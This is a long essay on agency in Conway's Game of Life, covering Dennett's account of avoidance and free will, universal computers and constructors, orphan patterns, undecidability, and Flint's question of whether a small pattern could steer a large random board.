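Two gliders approach a block on the board below. The nearer one, travelling down and to the right, will serve as a signal. The other, travelling down and to the left, is the threat.

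```
step 0          step 8          step 20
...........#    ............    ............
.........##.    ............    ............
..#.#.....##    .........#..    ............
...##.......    .......##...    ............
...#........    ##......##..    ##..........
............    ##..........    ##....#.....
.##.........    ............    ....##......
.##.........    ............    .....##.....
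```

The signal clips the block, and eight steps later the signal is gone and the block is two cells higher and one cell further left. The threat then passes below the block without touching it. If the signal is missing from the starting board, the threat reaches the block at step 20. By step 26 only a seven-cell pattern remains, which then spreads.

A second board has no signal, and its block starts in the higher position. The threat misses this block too, but only because the block was never in the way. From step 8 onwards the two boards are identical, so nobody could tell from them which block had dodged. Any difference between the two cases must lie in their earlier steps, or in what would have happened from other starting points.

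The signal alone doesn't make the first block an avoider. For gliders travelling in the threat's direction, the move takes the block out of the way on three diagonals but puts it in the way on three others. If signals arrived at random, moving would make the block no safer.

Suppose instead that a device further out sends the signal only when a glider is coming along one of the three diagonals from which the move is an escape. The move now depends on the threat, through the signal, whereas the lucky block's move did not. The avoider is the block and the device together, since the block alone would respond to a false alarm in the same way. The signal has to arrive well ahead of the glider, so the speed of signals limits what such a device can do.

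In Dennett's account, a designer installs the device because it protects the block, and natural selection has the same role in living things. In a review of the book, Fischer (2003) describes Dennett's account of how simple organisms evolve into creatures that think about possible threats and make choices to escape them. This history explains what the device is for, but it isn't needed to explain how the device works, since an identical device that formed by chance in a soup would protect the block equally well.

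The example also shows how determinism differs from fatalism, the belief that what happens to you will happen whatever you do. Dennett told Reason that "fatalism is determinism with you left out." The state at step 0 determines that the block will survive, but it does so partly through the signal.

### Was the glider ever going to hit it?

Dennett's imaginary critic, Conrad, objects that real avoidance turns something that was going to happen into something that doesn't happen. The board at step 0 already determined that the collision wouldn't happen, so on this view the block avoided nothing.

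Dennett answers with the example of seeing a baseball coming at you and ducking. In one sense the ball was never going to hit you, because the light bouncing off it was already causing you to move. We still say you avoided it. If Conrad's standard ruled out every such case in a deterministic world, we would have no word for the difference between people who duck and people who get hit.

"Going to" has two uses here. Someone who tracks only the threat and the block will say they are going to collide, but someone who also tracks the signal will say they aren't. Dennett uses "avoidance" for whatever makes the first forecast fail. This seems a fair account of the everyday word, and Steward accepts the premise for most of the paper.

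Steward's main objection concerns step 4. The collision that the block avoided never took place. People who think that determinism makes everything inevitable mean only the events that do happen, such as the block's move and its survival. If the argument shows only that the collision wasn't inevitable, every opponent can agree with it.

Steward adds two premises on Dennett's behalf so that the argument reaches a conclusion opponents would deny. The first is that an avoidable event could have come about. The second is that if it could have come about, then what happened instead was not inevitable. The argument then depends on what "could have" means.

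### "Could have" on nearby boards

Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, offer a reading of those words that fits a deterministic world. They picture a possible world, in simplified form, as a function that assigns 1 to each point in space and time where there is matter and 0 to every other point. The history of a Life board is a function of this kind, with cells for points and steps for times. Possibility is then relative to a chosen set of worlds, X:

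φ is possible relative to X if φ is true in at least one world in X.

Their test case comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a short putt and insisted he could have holed it. Suppose X contains only worlds that match ours exactly just before the putt. Under determinism there is only one, and Austin misses in it. Taylor and Dennett see no good reason to make X so small. If it also contains worlds that differ slightly, Austin may hole the putt in some of them, and then his claim is true. X can also be too large. A hopeless golfer holes the putt in a world where he has had years of lessons, but that isn't what anyone means by saying he could have holed it.

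In Life, X is a set of starting boards, much like the contexts in Krakovna and Kumar's definition of robustness. The block could not have been hit if X contains only the board drawn above, but it could have been if X also contains the same board without the signal. Taylor and Dennett treat causes in a similar way, giving most weight to necessity. Suppose every board in X has the threat on that diagonal. The signal then counts as a cause of the block's survival if the block survives only on boards where the signal arrives.

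Critics of free will often ask whether a person would have acted differently if the universe were wound back to exactly the same state. Dennett's *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* argues that nobody can assess an ability by "replaying the tape". Anyone can replay the tape in Life, and a thousand runs from the same start will all give the same result. This is true both of the block that dodges and of the one that was never in danger, so we can only tell them apart by running Life from different starts.

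Steward replies that "inevitable" must then be relative to X as well. The block's survival was inevitable relative to the actual board, but not relative to a broad set of boards. Determinism therefore implies inevitability in one clear sense, and Dennett has shown only that there is another sense in which it doesn't.

Dennett had tried to rule out the narrow sense by asking for whom an event is supposed to be inevitable. He argued that the universe isn't an agent with an interest in avoiding anything, and that particular agents do avoid things. Steward answers that a word's origin doesn't fix its meaning. "Impossible" comes from a verb meaning "to be able", yet we call things impossible without thinking of any agent. It makes sense to say that a Life board was bound to develop as it did. Steward is right, and the conclusion in step 5 fails unless it is qualified.

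Steward also doubts that "could have" is about other worlds. What Austin does in nearby worlds shows what he would or might have done, but not that he had the ability to do it, since a complete beginner might hole the putt by luck. "Austin could have holed it" means that he had an ability, in the actual world, at that moment. And if we had to check what he could do in other worlds, rather than what he does, we would need still more worlds to settle each of those cases.

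This is a good description of how people talk, and it suits the block. With its device in place, the block has a way of escaping certain gliders even on a board where none ever comes. But Steward goes much further and holds that Life contains no alternative possibilities. Either its patterns never really avoid anything, or they avoid things that could not have happened. Steward thinks our world does contain alternatives, so we would need a very good reason to believe that it is deterministic. This has the strange consequence that the truth of Austin's remark about his putt depends on fundamental physics.

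### Does an open path have to start from here?

Fischer agrees with Dennett that people in a deterministic world can be morally responsible, but thinks Dennett dismisses the narrow kind of possibility too quickly. On Fischer's view, when we deliberate, we picture several paths leading from our actual past, and an option is useful to us only if we can "get there from here". On Taylor and Dennett's reading, each alternative may have a slightly different past, which Fischer finds hard to accept as a picture of freedom.

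The block could have stayed where it was at step 8 only if the starting board had been different or some cell had broken the rule, and nothing on the board can cause either.

Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument generalizes the point. If determinism is true, the remote past and the laws of nature together entail everything we do. Neither is up to us, so what we do isn't up to us either. Taylor and Dennett claim this argument contains an elementary mistake. In their version, it depends on the assumption that anyone with the power to cause one event also has the power to cause whatever that event logically guarantees. They say an agent has the power to cause an event if, in nearby worlds, the event happens only when the agent acts in a certain way. The assumption is false on that definition. On nearby boards the block moves only if the device sends a signal, so the device has the power to cause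 the move. The move guarantees that there is a block, but there is also a block on boards where the device does nothing, so the device doesn't have the power to cause there to be a block.

*Dennett and Taylor's Alleged Refutation of the Consequence Argument* (Gustafsson 2020) shows that their objection refutes only a weak version of the argument. A better version uses a more modest rule: if using a power would make one statement true, and that statement guarantees another, then using the power would make the other true as well. This rule doesn't give anyone a new power, so it is compatible with Taylor and Dennett's definition. The argument still needs the premises that, however anyone used their powers, the remote past would have been the same and the laws would still be true.

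The real disagreement between the two sides is over those premises. Ackermans (2017) reports in *Compatibilism and the Basic Argument* that Dennett called holding the past fixed "down to the last electron" unmotivated. In the abstract of *Natural Freedom*, Dennett grants that some definable kinds of free will are incompatible with determinism, and asks whether they matter. According to *Free Will and Modal Responsibility* (2025), both sides now accept that the argument rules out at most one specific kind of possibility.

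Ackermans suggests a compromise: hold fixed only what we know of the past. Several futures are compatible with that knowledge, so our options do branch off a shared past as we know it. This would suit an embedded agent, which is too small to record the whole board. But it counts too many things as options. If a prisoner doesn't know that the door is locked, walking out is compatible with everything he knows, so it would count as one of his options.

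Fischer says broad possibility is useful because we don't know the past in detail. That can't be the whole explanation, because even when we know every cell in Life, we still need to consider other starting boards to tell an avoider from a lucky block. Narrow possibility doesn't help, since it gives the same result for every pattern. Life is a poor way to find out whether narrow possibility matters for blame and praise, because we don't hold blocks responsible for anything.

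Chance would not make the block any safer either. Taylor and Dennett, quoted in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, say that indeterminism adds no worthwhile possibilities or competences. If the device tossed a coin before sending each signal, the same starting board would have two possible futures, and in one the glider would hit the block.

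## What does Turing universality prove about agents in Life?

The device that warns a block of an approaching glider is a very simple machine. Life can contain much more elaborate ones because it is Turing universal, meaning that a suitable starting pattern can carry out any computation that a computer can. How far this shows that Life can contain any agent depends on what the known machines do and where they do it.

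### Gliders as bits

Life computers usually send data as a stream of gliders. A glider in its expected place means 1 and a gap means 0. The simplest logic gate, NOT, needs only one glider gun (Stanford University, 2001). The gun's stream crosses the input stream at a right angle, timed so that gliders from the two streams meet and destroy each other, so a gun glider gets through only where the input has a gap.

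Rendell (2014), in *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life*, explains how Conway made the other gates from the same collision. The stream from a gun crosses input A and then input B:

```
input A                     1 0 1 1 0
gun stream after A          0 1 0 0 1    NOT A
input B                     1 1 0 1 0
B after the gun stream      1 0 0 1 0    A AND B
gun stream after B          0 0 0 0 1    neither A nor B
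```

Sending the last line through another NOT gate gives A OR B. These three gates are enough for any finite logic circuit.

The timing is harder than the logic. Ordinary guns fire every 30 steps, and two of their streams cannot cross without collisions. Conway thinned each stream to one glider every 60 steps, which leaves room for another stream to pass through. Turning a glider was also hard. Wolfram's *What Can We Learn about Engineering and Innovation from Half a Century* describes a reflector from 1971 that works only if the glider arrives at the right point in a 15-step cycle. In 1996, Paul Callahan finally found a reflector made of still lifes, which has no cycle to match.

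### Memory and a complete machine

A universal computer needs unlimited storage as well as logic. Conway proposed storing a number as the distance between a block and a fixed starting point. One group of gliders pushes the block farther out to add one, and another pulls it back to subtract one. The board is infinite, so the number has no upper limit. Conway's version needed 30 gliders to add one. In 1990 Dean Hickerson built a version that pushes the block with three gliders and pulls it with two.

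A few such counters can replace a computer's whole memory, because a long string of 0s and 1s can be read as one binary number. But the method is slow. Paul Chapman built a universal machine with 12 counters in 2002, and it took 32.5 million steps to add 1 and 1.

Rendell wanted people to be able to follow the machine's operation by eye, so he built a Turing machine, which has a long tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a table of instructions. The table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next for each combination of symbol and internal state. Rendell stores the two halves of the tape as two stacks, one on each side of the head. Each move of the head removes a symbol from one stack and adds a symbol to the other.

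Each place in a stack can hold three gliders between two walls made of glider streams. When a trapped glider reaches a wall, the kickback reaction sends it back. The machine releases a symbol by leaving a gap in the wall at the right moment. The instruction table consists of loops in which gliders circulate. The smallest loop takes 240 steps and has room for eight gliders (Rendell, *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life*).

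The first version, from 2000, had a short fixed tape. LifeWiki's *Universal computer* dates the universal version to 2010 and the version with an unlimited tape to 2011. In the 2011 version, two convoys of moving patterns travel outwards from the machine and build new stack places faster than it can use them. Rendell tested the universal machine by having it simulate a smaller Turing machine that doubles a string of three symbols. The smaller machine needed 29 cycles to do this, and simulating it took the universal machine 6,113 cycles, or 141 million steps in Life.

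### Machines that build

A universal constructor can be programmed to build any pattern that colliding gliders can build. biggieblog's *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* explains how it can do this without sending gliders from every direction at exact times. The constructor first builds an arrangement of still lifes that releases the required gliders, correctly timed, when a single glider sets it off. It can build this arrangement with a slow salvo, a series of gliders that all travel in the same direction. Each glider arrives after the previous reaction has settled, so the exact spacing doesn't matter. Any machine that can fire slow salvos along the right diagonals is therefore a universal constructor.

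In 2009 Adam Goucher built a pattern that is both a universal computer and a constructor. It consists of five kinds of still life. Slow salvos can make all five, so the machine could in principle build a copy of itself.

For years the self-copying patterns that enthusiasts actually ran in Life made only one copy each, so their numbers did not grow. Goucher's 0E0P metacell was the first whose numbers can grow without limit. A metacell is a large pattern that behaves like a single cell of some cellular automaton. Goucher announced this one on the blog cp4space, in *Fully self-directed replication* (2018). It can imitate a cell of any automaton with eight states and four neighbours per cell, provided that empty space in that automaton stays empty. It works in cycles:

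1. It receives a signal from 1 to 7 from each neighbouring metacell, and counts 0 for each neighbouring site that is empty.
2. It looks up the four signals (a, b, c, d) at position 512a + 64b + 8c + d of a table with 4,096 entries. The entry is its new state.
3. If the new state is 0, it destroys itself. Otherwise it builds a new metacell in each empty neighbouring site, sends its state to all four neighbours, and then destroys itself.

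Changing the table changes the automaton. In one demonstration, a metacell multiplies until there are 13, and then 12 of them destroy themselves, leaving an exact copy of the original.

According to LifeWiki's *Unit cell*, David Bell made the first metacell for Life itself in 1996. A later and better-known one, the OTCA metapixel, needs 35,328 steps of Life for each step it imitates (Ghassaei, 2020). An 0E0P metacell in state 0 is empty space, but earlier metacells worked only with support circuitry around them, so even the empty parts of the imitated board had to be full of machinery.

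This makes it far larger and slower. During construction, Goucher wrote in the forum thread *Sample metapatterns made of Calcyman's metacells* that he expected a cycle to take 2³⁴ or 2³⁶ steps (about 17 or 69 billion) and a metacell to measure 131,072 or 262,144 cells on each side, the square root of the number of steps.

### Fifteen gliders, or a single row

A constructor's instructions normally take up a lot of space. In 2022 a group of Life enthusiasts showed that 15 gliders on an otherwise empty board can build any pattern that can be built from gliders, and leave nothing else behind. Because 15 gliders can build infinitely many patterns, the instructions must lie in the distances between the gliders.

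Most of the gliders collide to form four engines, which travel diagonally at one cell every 12 steps and leave debris behind them. One engine starts very far away and approaches the others, and gliders travel to it and back. Suppose it is D cells away when a glider sets out. The two approach each other at 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 of a cell per step, so they meet after 3D steps. The engine is then 3D/4 cells away, and the returning glider takes another 3D steps. In those 6D steps the engine advances D/2 cells, so each round trip halves the distance.

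The reply also shows whether the halving left a remainder. If the distance is 13 units, it shrinks to 6, then 3, then 1, and the replies are 1, 0, 1, 1, which is 13 in binary with the lowest digit first. The starting distance can therefore encode any program written in 0s and 1s. The program controls a construction arm, which builds the chosen pattern and the spaceships that delete the engines' trails.

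Dave Greene and Goucher had the first workable plan in 2018, and it needed 329 gliders. Enthusiasts then replaced most of its stationary machinery with streams of gliders from moving engines, and further savings reduced the number to 32. In September 2020 Daniel Vargas found that a single engine could also serve as the distant approaching object, replacing a spaceship that required more gliders. His design needed only four engines and reduced the number to 17. On November 9, 2022 Pavel Grankovskiy completed a demonstration for 16 gliders, including the clean-up, and the 15-glider version followed.

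Nobody can run such a construction from its real starting position. The starting distance must encode about 1.2 million bits for building a better construction arm, so it is on the order of 2¹²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ cells. The demonstration takes 28 bits from the distance and the rest from added streams of spaceships. The result also does not cover patterns that gliders cannot make. cp4space's *29-year-old Conway conjecture settled* reports one, found by Ilkka Törmä and Ville Salo, that can exist at one step only if it was already there the step before.

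Another nine-year collaboration produced a spaceship that begins as a single row of cells. According to LifeWiki's *Unidimensional spaceship*, a user called Hippo.69 completed it on December 1, 2025. The row is 3,707,300,605 cells long, with about 30.6 million of them on, and consists mostly of blinkers. A small reaction at one end burns through the blinkers, and their spacing determines which spaceships it gives off. These spaceships build a machine that reads the rest of the row as a tape. The machine then builds a universal constructor, which rebuilds the whole row two cells further along, 133,076,755,768 steps after the start. Hippo.69 has since completed four shorter versions. The last of these, from March 31, 2026, is 544,434,677 cells long and takes about 15.6 billion steps.

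### Four claims about agents

*Winning Ways*, the 1982 book in which Conway and two co-authors published the proof of universality, soon moves on to living things. As Rendell reports, it proposes that patterns can reproduce, and then that a large enough random board will inevitably contain reproducing patterns that compete and evolve. This line of thought combines four claims that need different evidence:

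1. Life can run any program.
2. Life can run a program that models an agent in a simulated world.
3. Life can host a machine that senses and changes the Life board around it.
4. Such a machine can survive on a board that isn't otherwise empty.

Rendell's machine and its predecessors show that Life can run any program, so no general method can tell whether a given pattern will ever die out. Life can therefore also simulate any agent, as long as a program can compute both the agent and its world. This excludes AIXI, which is not computable, but includes approximations to it and any agent that runs on an ordinary computer.

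Running such a program doesn't give the simulated agent any contact with the Life board. Rendell points out that a Turing machine communicates with the outside world only through its tape. The agent's world is on the tape too, and the programmer can give the agent a Cartesian boundary there. For example, Dennett's chess computer can defend its king, but no chess move will deflect a glider about to hit the computer's memory.

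A computer can even transform the Life board in ways unrelated to its program. During the string-doubling test, Rendell's machine grew from 692,000 on cells to 971 million, about two thirds of them in gliders. The convoys that extend the tape would have caused the same growth whatever string the machine was doubling.

Universal constructors go further, because their programs determine what appears on the Life board. They are also extremely retargetable in Krakovna and Kumar's sense. In the 15-glider design, one can choose a different result by moving only the few gliders that form the distant engine. This changes a few dozen cells, although the gliders may have to move an enormous distance. But the construction works only on an empty board. A constructor is called universal because of the range of things it can build, even if it can build them in only one environment.

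Constructors also do very little sensing. A pattern in Life can detect an object only by interacting with it, which often damages the object. One of Chapman's machines tests whether a counter is at zero by firing at the place where the counter's block sits when the count is zero. If the block is there, the test destroys it and the machine has to replace it. This works because the designer has planned for the only two possible cases, a block or nothing.

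It is hard to destroy an object in Life without knowing what it is. biggieblog considers a machine that would build and destroy every possible object in turn, until a signal told it to stop at the right one. The idea fails partly for this reason and partly because some objects release spaceships that nothing can catch. A machine clearing the ash of a random board would face the same difficulty. Machines can therefore sense and act on the Life board in prepared cases, but universality does not provide a general method for either.

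The proofs show that for every program there is a pattern that runs it when alone on the board. They don't cover the many boards that also contain other objects, so they neither establish nor rule out that the pattern would survive there. A computer that withstands collisions may be possible, but someone would have to design and test one.

The known designs are not promising. In Chapman's second machine, a signal that selects the next instruction can be so slow that a newer signal overtakes it. The machine then carries out two instructions at once, each of which can trigger more, and the number of false signals grows exponentially. Inserting an instruction that does nothing corrects the timing. But if one badly timed signal can cause this failure, a stray glider that looks like a signal could cause it too.

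*Winning Ways* correctly argues that an infinite random board contains replicators. Such a board contains every finite pattern, including a replicator in the middle of a huge empty region. Effects travel at most one cell per step, so a margin of T empty cells protects the replicator for at least T steps. But its descendants have to spread into the debris beyond the empty region, and the existence of the first replicator is no evidence that they can.

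### Can a simulation make Life sturdier?

An optimist might answer that a universal machine can also run programs that correct errors, so if Life is too fragile for agents, one could use it to simulate a sturdier automaton and put the agents there. For example, someone could program the 0E0P metacell with a rule that repairs isolated errors, such as one that makes each cell copy the majority of its neighbours.

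Such a rule would correct a metacell that was in state 3 when it should have been in state 5. A stray glider from the underlying Life board is unlikely to cause an error of that kind. It might destroy one block in the circuit that reads the table, after which the metacell might send no signal, send signals at the wrong time, or dissolve into debris that spreads to its neighbours. The simulated rule's table lists only the eight states, so it has no entry for any of these failures. Some hits might only change one valid signal to another, and the rule could repair those errors.

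The metacell destroys itself every cycle, which might clear away damaged parts along with the sound ones. But the demolition follows a fixed plan for an intact machine, so if a collision has moved some of the parts, it may miss them or set off further reactions. Debris in a neighbouring site is also a danger, because it sends no valid signal and the metacell builds on top of it as if the site were empty.

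The simulated agents also could not detect the glider before it arrived. Signals in their world travel at most one metacell per cycle. On Goucher's larger planned figures, a cycle takes 2³⁶ steps and a metacell is 2¹⁸ cells wide, a distance that a glider in empty space covers in 2²⁰ steps. The glider is 65,536 times as fast as the fastest possible signal in the simulation, so it could travel the width of thousands of metacells and wreck part of an agent before the agent's world advanced one step.

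## What can no pattern bring about?

A universal constructor can build anything that colliding gliders can build, but gliders cannot build every pattern. The most extreme exceptions are orphans, finite patterns that no earlier state can produce. A board that contains an orphan has no predecessor, so it can only be a starting board. The statistician John Tukey named such boards Gardens of Eden.

### Why orphans exist

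A counting argument proves that Life has orphans without finding one. It starts with two five-by-five blocks, one with every cell off and one with only the central cell on. In the second block, the central cell dies at the next step because all its neighbours are off. The eight cells around it each have one on neighbour, so they stay off. The outer 16 cells aren't neighbours of the central cell, so it doesn't affect them. Swapping one block for the other therefore never changes the future, whatever surrounds them.

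Now divide a square of 5k by 5k cells into k² such blocks. Each block has 2²⁵ states, but two of them are interchangeable, so at most (2²⁵ − 1)^(k²) states of the square can have different results. The square determines the next state of all its cells except those along its edge. That leaves an inner square 5k − 2 cells wide, which has 2^((5k − 2)²) possible patterns. If

(2²⁵ − 1)^(k²) < 2^((5k − 2)²),

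there are more patterns than ways to produce them, and at least one is an orphan. Since log₂(2²⁵ − 1) is about 25 − 4.3 × 10⁻⁸, the condition amounts to

4.3 × 10⁻⁸ k² > 20k − 4,

which holds once k passes about 4.65 × 10⁸. The left side is what the interchangeable blocks lose, and it grows with the square's area. The right side is the number of cells along the edge, which grows only with its width. The proof guarantees an orphan in a square about 2.3 billion cells wide.

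Edward Moore showed in 1962 that this reasoning works for any cellular automaton on a square grid. If two different finite patterns can replace each other anywhere without changing the future, the automaton has orphans. John Myhill proved the converse a year later, so an automaton has a Garden of Eden exactly when it has such a pair of patterns.

Actual orphans are far smaller than the proof requires. Roger Banks and colleagues at MIT found the first in 1971, in a rectangle of 33 by 9 cells. The smallest now known, which Steven Eker found in January 2017 according to Flammenkamp, in *Garden of Eden / Orphan*, fits in 11 by 9:

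```
. . # # . # # # . # .
. # . . # . # . # . .
# . # # # . . # # # .
. # . # . # . . # . #
. # # # . . # # . . #
# # . . . # # . . # .
# . # . # . # # # . .
# . . # . # . . # . .
. # # # . . # # # # .
```

Only 88 of these 99 cells matter, 50 of them on and 38 off. LifeWiki's *Garden of Eden* lists a different orphan as the record holder for the smallest rectangle, 12 by 8, and another for the fewest on cells, 45. Computer searches have ruled out any orphan within a 7 by 7 square.

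Because an orphan can be this small, almost every large board contains one. If coin tosses set the cells, a particular 88-cell orphan appears at a given place with probability 1/2⁸⁸, or about 1 in 3 × 10²⁶. A board of 10⁶⁰ cells should therefore contain around 3 × 10³³ copies of it. A designer who picked a large target board at random would almost certainly pick one that could never arise.

Proving that a pattern is an orphan can be much harder than proving that it isn't, because one has to exclude every possible predecessor. A single predecessor proves that a pattern isn't an orphan, and anyone can check it by applying the rule once. Salo and Törmä (2023), in *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life*, constructed patterns that have a predecessor exactly when some input makes a chosen logic circuit output 1. A fast method for telling whether any pattern is an orphan would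 therefore also tell whether such an input exists, and nobody knows a fast method for that. For infinite boards that repeat in both directions, they proved that no method can determine in every case whether a predecessor exists.

### Still lifes that nobody can build

In 1972 Conway offered $50 to anyone who could settle whether a stable pattern can have only itself as a predecessor, ignoring debris that fades away at some distance. According to cp4space, an oscillator would have qualified for the 1972 question, but a stronger version in a 1992 email required a still life.

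Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, used a still life to settle one reading of the question. They searched by computer for patterns that fill the whole board with copies of a small unit and have no predecessor other than themselves. They named one of these, which has a six-by-six unit, kynnös, Finnish for something tilled.

An infinite pattern can't serve as a still life on a finite patch of board, so they looked for a finite piece of kynnös with the same property. Their program takes a large piece and finds the cells that have the same value in every possible predecessor. It discards the rest and repeats the test on what remains, because a smaller piece may force fewer cells. This process left nothing of the other repeating patterns they had tried, but it left a patch of kynnös, which they trimmed to 22 by 28 cells with the corners missing.

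If this patch is on the board now, it was in the same place one step ago, and so on back to the start. Gliders therefore cannot build any still life that contains it. The smallest such still life has 306 on cells. Enthusiasts have since found other such patches, and LifeWiki's *Unique father problem* gives the current record for the smallest still life containing one as 154 on cells, set in April 2025 by a user called 400spartans. LifeWiki also reports that gliders can build every still life with up to 22 on cells, so the smallest unbuildable one has between 23 and 154.

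A glider can destroy the kynnös patch, and nothing can put it back. A machine that contained the patch could never repair it. In Krakovna and Kumar's terms, if the target is the set of all boards that contain the patch, no pattern achieves it in any context unless the patch is already on the starting board.

Salo and Törmä left open stronger readings of Conway's question. Their patch covers only part of the still life, and one could ask for a still life in which every on cell must have been there before.

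### How much history a state can have

Some states can arise, but only early in a run. Conway's other prize question from 1972 was whether a state can have a predecessor but no state two steps before it. It stayed open until 2016, when a forum user called mtve found states whose longest chains of predecessors are one, two and three steps long. Salo and Törmä proved that such a state exists for every number of steps n.

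The proof uses another repeating pattern, köynnös (Finnish for "vine"), which also has no predecessor but itself. Changing one of its cells causes damage that spreads left and right by one column per step, so after n steps the damage is 2n + 1 columns wide. Suppose a large piece of this board is cut out with the damage in the middle. The undamaged cells can only come from köynnös, so any predecessor of the piece must have köynnös around the damage, and the damage must be one column narrower on each side. The damage is therefore at most one column wide n steps back, and one step before that there is no room for it. But undamaged köynnös would have stayed undamaged, so the piece can be traced back n steps and no further.

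The first pattern, kynnös, can form a closed ring. If the ring is at least 22 cells thick, nothing outside can affect the cells inside without permanently destroying the ring. While the ring is intact, the m cells inside have at most 2^m states, so their states must eventually repeat. Adam Goucher realized that the ring could contain a slow clock. In this clock, a glider gun feeds a series of devices that each pass on one glider in four, and the last device eventually fires a glider into the ring. The state just before the impact has a long but finite chain of predecessors, which can be about 2^(n²/368) steps long in a square n cells wide.

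Salo and Törmä also used rings to show how hard it is to determine, given two patterns on the same region, whether the rest of the board can be filled so that the first eventually becomes the second. They put a computer inside a ring and included the intact ring in both patterns. If the ring is intact at the end, nothing has interfered with the computer, so the second pattern appears only if the computation has the right result. This makes the problem PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

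Unlike earlier proofs about computers in Life, this one holds for any surroundings, but only because it excludes runs in which the ring breaks. It gives no reason to expect a ring to last on a random board.

Two targets that are each possible alone can also be impossible together. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, Gan, Li and Zhu (2026) constructed a pattern that can occur arbitrarily late in a run, as can the same pattern turned by 90 degrees. The original pattern requires earlier states to contain a vertical lane of particular on and off cells, which is longer the earlier the state. The rotated one requires a horizontal lane in the same way. Far enough back, the lanes would cross and require different values for the same cell. The two patterns can therefore appear together on one board only for a limited time after the start, at most proportional to the distance between them.

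### More boards than a small region can choose from

In the control question, a designer sets every cell in a square 10²⁰ cells wide, in the corner of a board 10³⁰ cells wide. The square has 10⁴⁰ cells and the board has 10⁶⁰. Flint (2021) observes in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* that the designer can choose from 2^(10⁴⁰) settings, each of which leads to one final board, while the board has 2^(10⁶⁰) possible states. Even a designer who knew the state of every cell outside the square could therefore reach only a negligible fraction of those states.

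Almost all boards remain unreachable even if a tenth of the cells may be wrong. About 2^(0.47 × 10⁶⁰) boards are within that margin of any given board, so all the designer's settings together can come that close to at most 2^(0.47 × 10⁶⁰ + 10⁴⁰) boards, a tiny fraction of the total.

Flint therefore asks only for a final board that resembles a target with a short description, such as a giant smiley face. Resemblance can be much looser than getting most cells right. Suppose it only matters whether each square of 10¹⁰ by 10¹⁰ cells looks dark or light from a distance. The board has 10⁴⁰ of these squares, so there are 2^(10⁴⁰) possible pictures, as many as there are settings. Counting alone therefore doesn't rule out black-and-white pictures with up to 10⁴⁰ pixels, but it also doesn't show that any setting will produce one.

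### Why there is no general test for success

The designer of a pattern would like to know in advance whether it will work, but for some questions about a pattern's future, no method can give the right answer every time. This limit comes from Alan Turing's halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops.

Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. If the answer is yes, D runs forever, and if the answer is no, D stops. Given its own text, D would therefore stop exactly if it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

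Life can run any program, so the limits on predicting what programs do also apply to its patterns. For any program, one can design a finite pattern that runs it and then destroys itself completely if the program stops. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of how hard games and puzzles are to solve, credits this construction to *Winning Ways*. A general method for predicting whether patterns die out would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument applies to a pattern that emits a glider only when its program stops, so no general method can predict whether a pattern will ever emit one. *Emergence Explained* uses this argument to show that no method can always tell whether a run will settle down.

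Anyone can confirm that a pattern dies out by running it until it does, but if it hasn't died out yet, there may be no way to tell whether it ever will.

No method can always determine whether a pattern will die out on an otherwise empty board. A pattern that dies out there achieves one very simple target, the empty board, in a single context. A universal test for successful steering would have to determine whether any given pattern is robust for any given target across many contexts, so no such test can exist.

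The argument needs an infinite board. A finite board with N cells has 2^N states and must repeat one of them within 2^N steps, so a long enough simulation always settles the question. Flint's board is finite and has a deadline of 10⁶⁰ steps, so simulation could in principle check a starting board, but it would take 10¹²⁰ cell updates, which is too many to carry out. On a board small enough to simulate, testing a design on random starting boards would work well, because a design that succeeds on at most 99% of them has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 trials in a row.

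Undecidability also does not prevent proofs about particular machines. A designer needs only one pattern that works, and can choose one that makes the proof easier. For example, anyone can verify by hand that an eater absorbs a glider arriving on the correct diagonal. The computer check of the kynnös patch covers every possible predecessor, whatever is on the rest of the board.

But such proofs are rare. Salo and Törmä write that "no known pattern behaves predictably in a general context", and that they can say essentially nothing about typical random boards. They couldn't even rule out that every finite pattern has some larger frame that eventually keeps a chosen cell off forever, whatever lies beyond the frame. They strongly suspect this is false but have no proof.

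### Reacting to a glider

The speed of signals also limits what a machine in Life can do. A reader of Flint's essay objected that an AI in Life couldn't sense a glider quickly enough to build anything in front of it, because information travels no faster than the glider.

No pattern can travel diagonally through empty space faster than a glider. If a sensor detects a glider D cells from the machine along a diagonal, the glider will reach the machine in 4D steps. An alarm sent through empty space would take at least as long, so the machine would have no time to react.

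A wire can do better because its cells are already in place. If signals travelled along the glider's diagonal at two thirds of the speed of light, like those Greene's receiver accepts, the alarm would take 1.5D steps, leaving 2.5D steps to prepare. But the machine would need a wire for every direction a glider might come from, and gliders could hit the wires too.

Flint replied that signals in brains are also much slower than light, yet animals use light to learn about their surroundings. Animals don't have to block each photon, because a photon can upset only very small structures. By the same reasoning, a machine in Life would need to be so large or redundant that a single glider does it no serious harm, and known Life machines are not.

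The alternative is to build the defences beforehand. One reader suggested a wall of eaters, but an ordinary eater recovers from only one of the 56 ways a glider can hit it. Another reader, Oscar Cunningham, proposed a border a million cells thick, filled at random with blocks at a density of 0.1%. If that means one block per 1,000 cells, a glider would hit a block after about 83 cells on average, since it can strike one along 12 diagonals, and would have almost no chance of getting through. But most of those collisions destroy the block or turn it into something else, so the border would wear away under steady bombardment unless the machine could replace the blocks.

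## Can a small pattern steer a large random board?

The control question is whether a machine can survive and also rearrange everything beyond its border. A border of blocks could at best keep the machine alive. In Flint's version, the board is 10³⁰ cells wide, and the designer fills a corner square 10²⁰ cells wide without seeing the random cells on the rest of the board. The goal is for the whole board to look as much as possible like a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps.

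The square covers only one in every 10²⁰ cells of the board, but the designer has plenty of time. A glider in empty space needs about 4 × 10³⁰ steps to travel the width of the board, so it could make 2.5 × 10²⁹ crossings before the deadline. Even a single machine as wide as the square would have time to sweep the whole board. It would have to cover 10¹⁰ strips, each 10³⁰ cells long, so it could spend 10²⁰ steps on each cell it moves forward.

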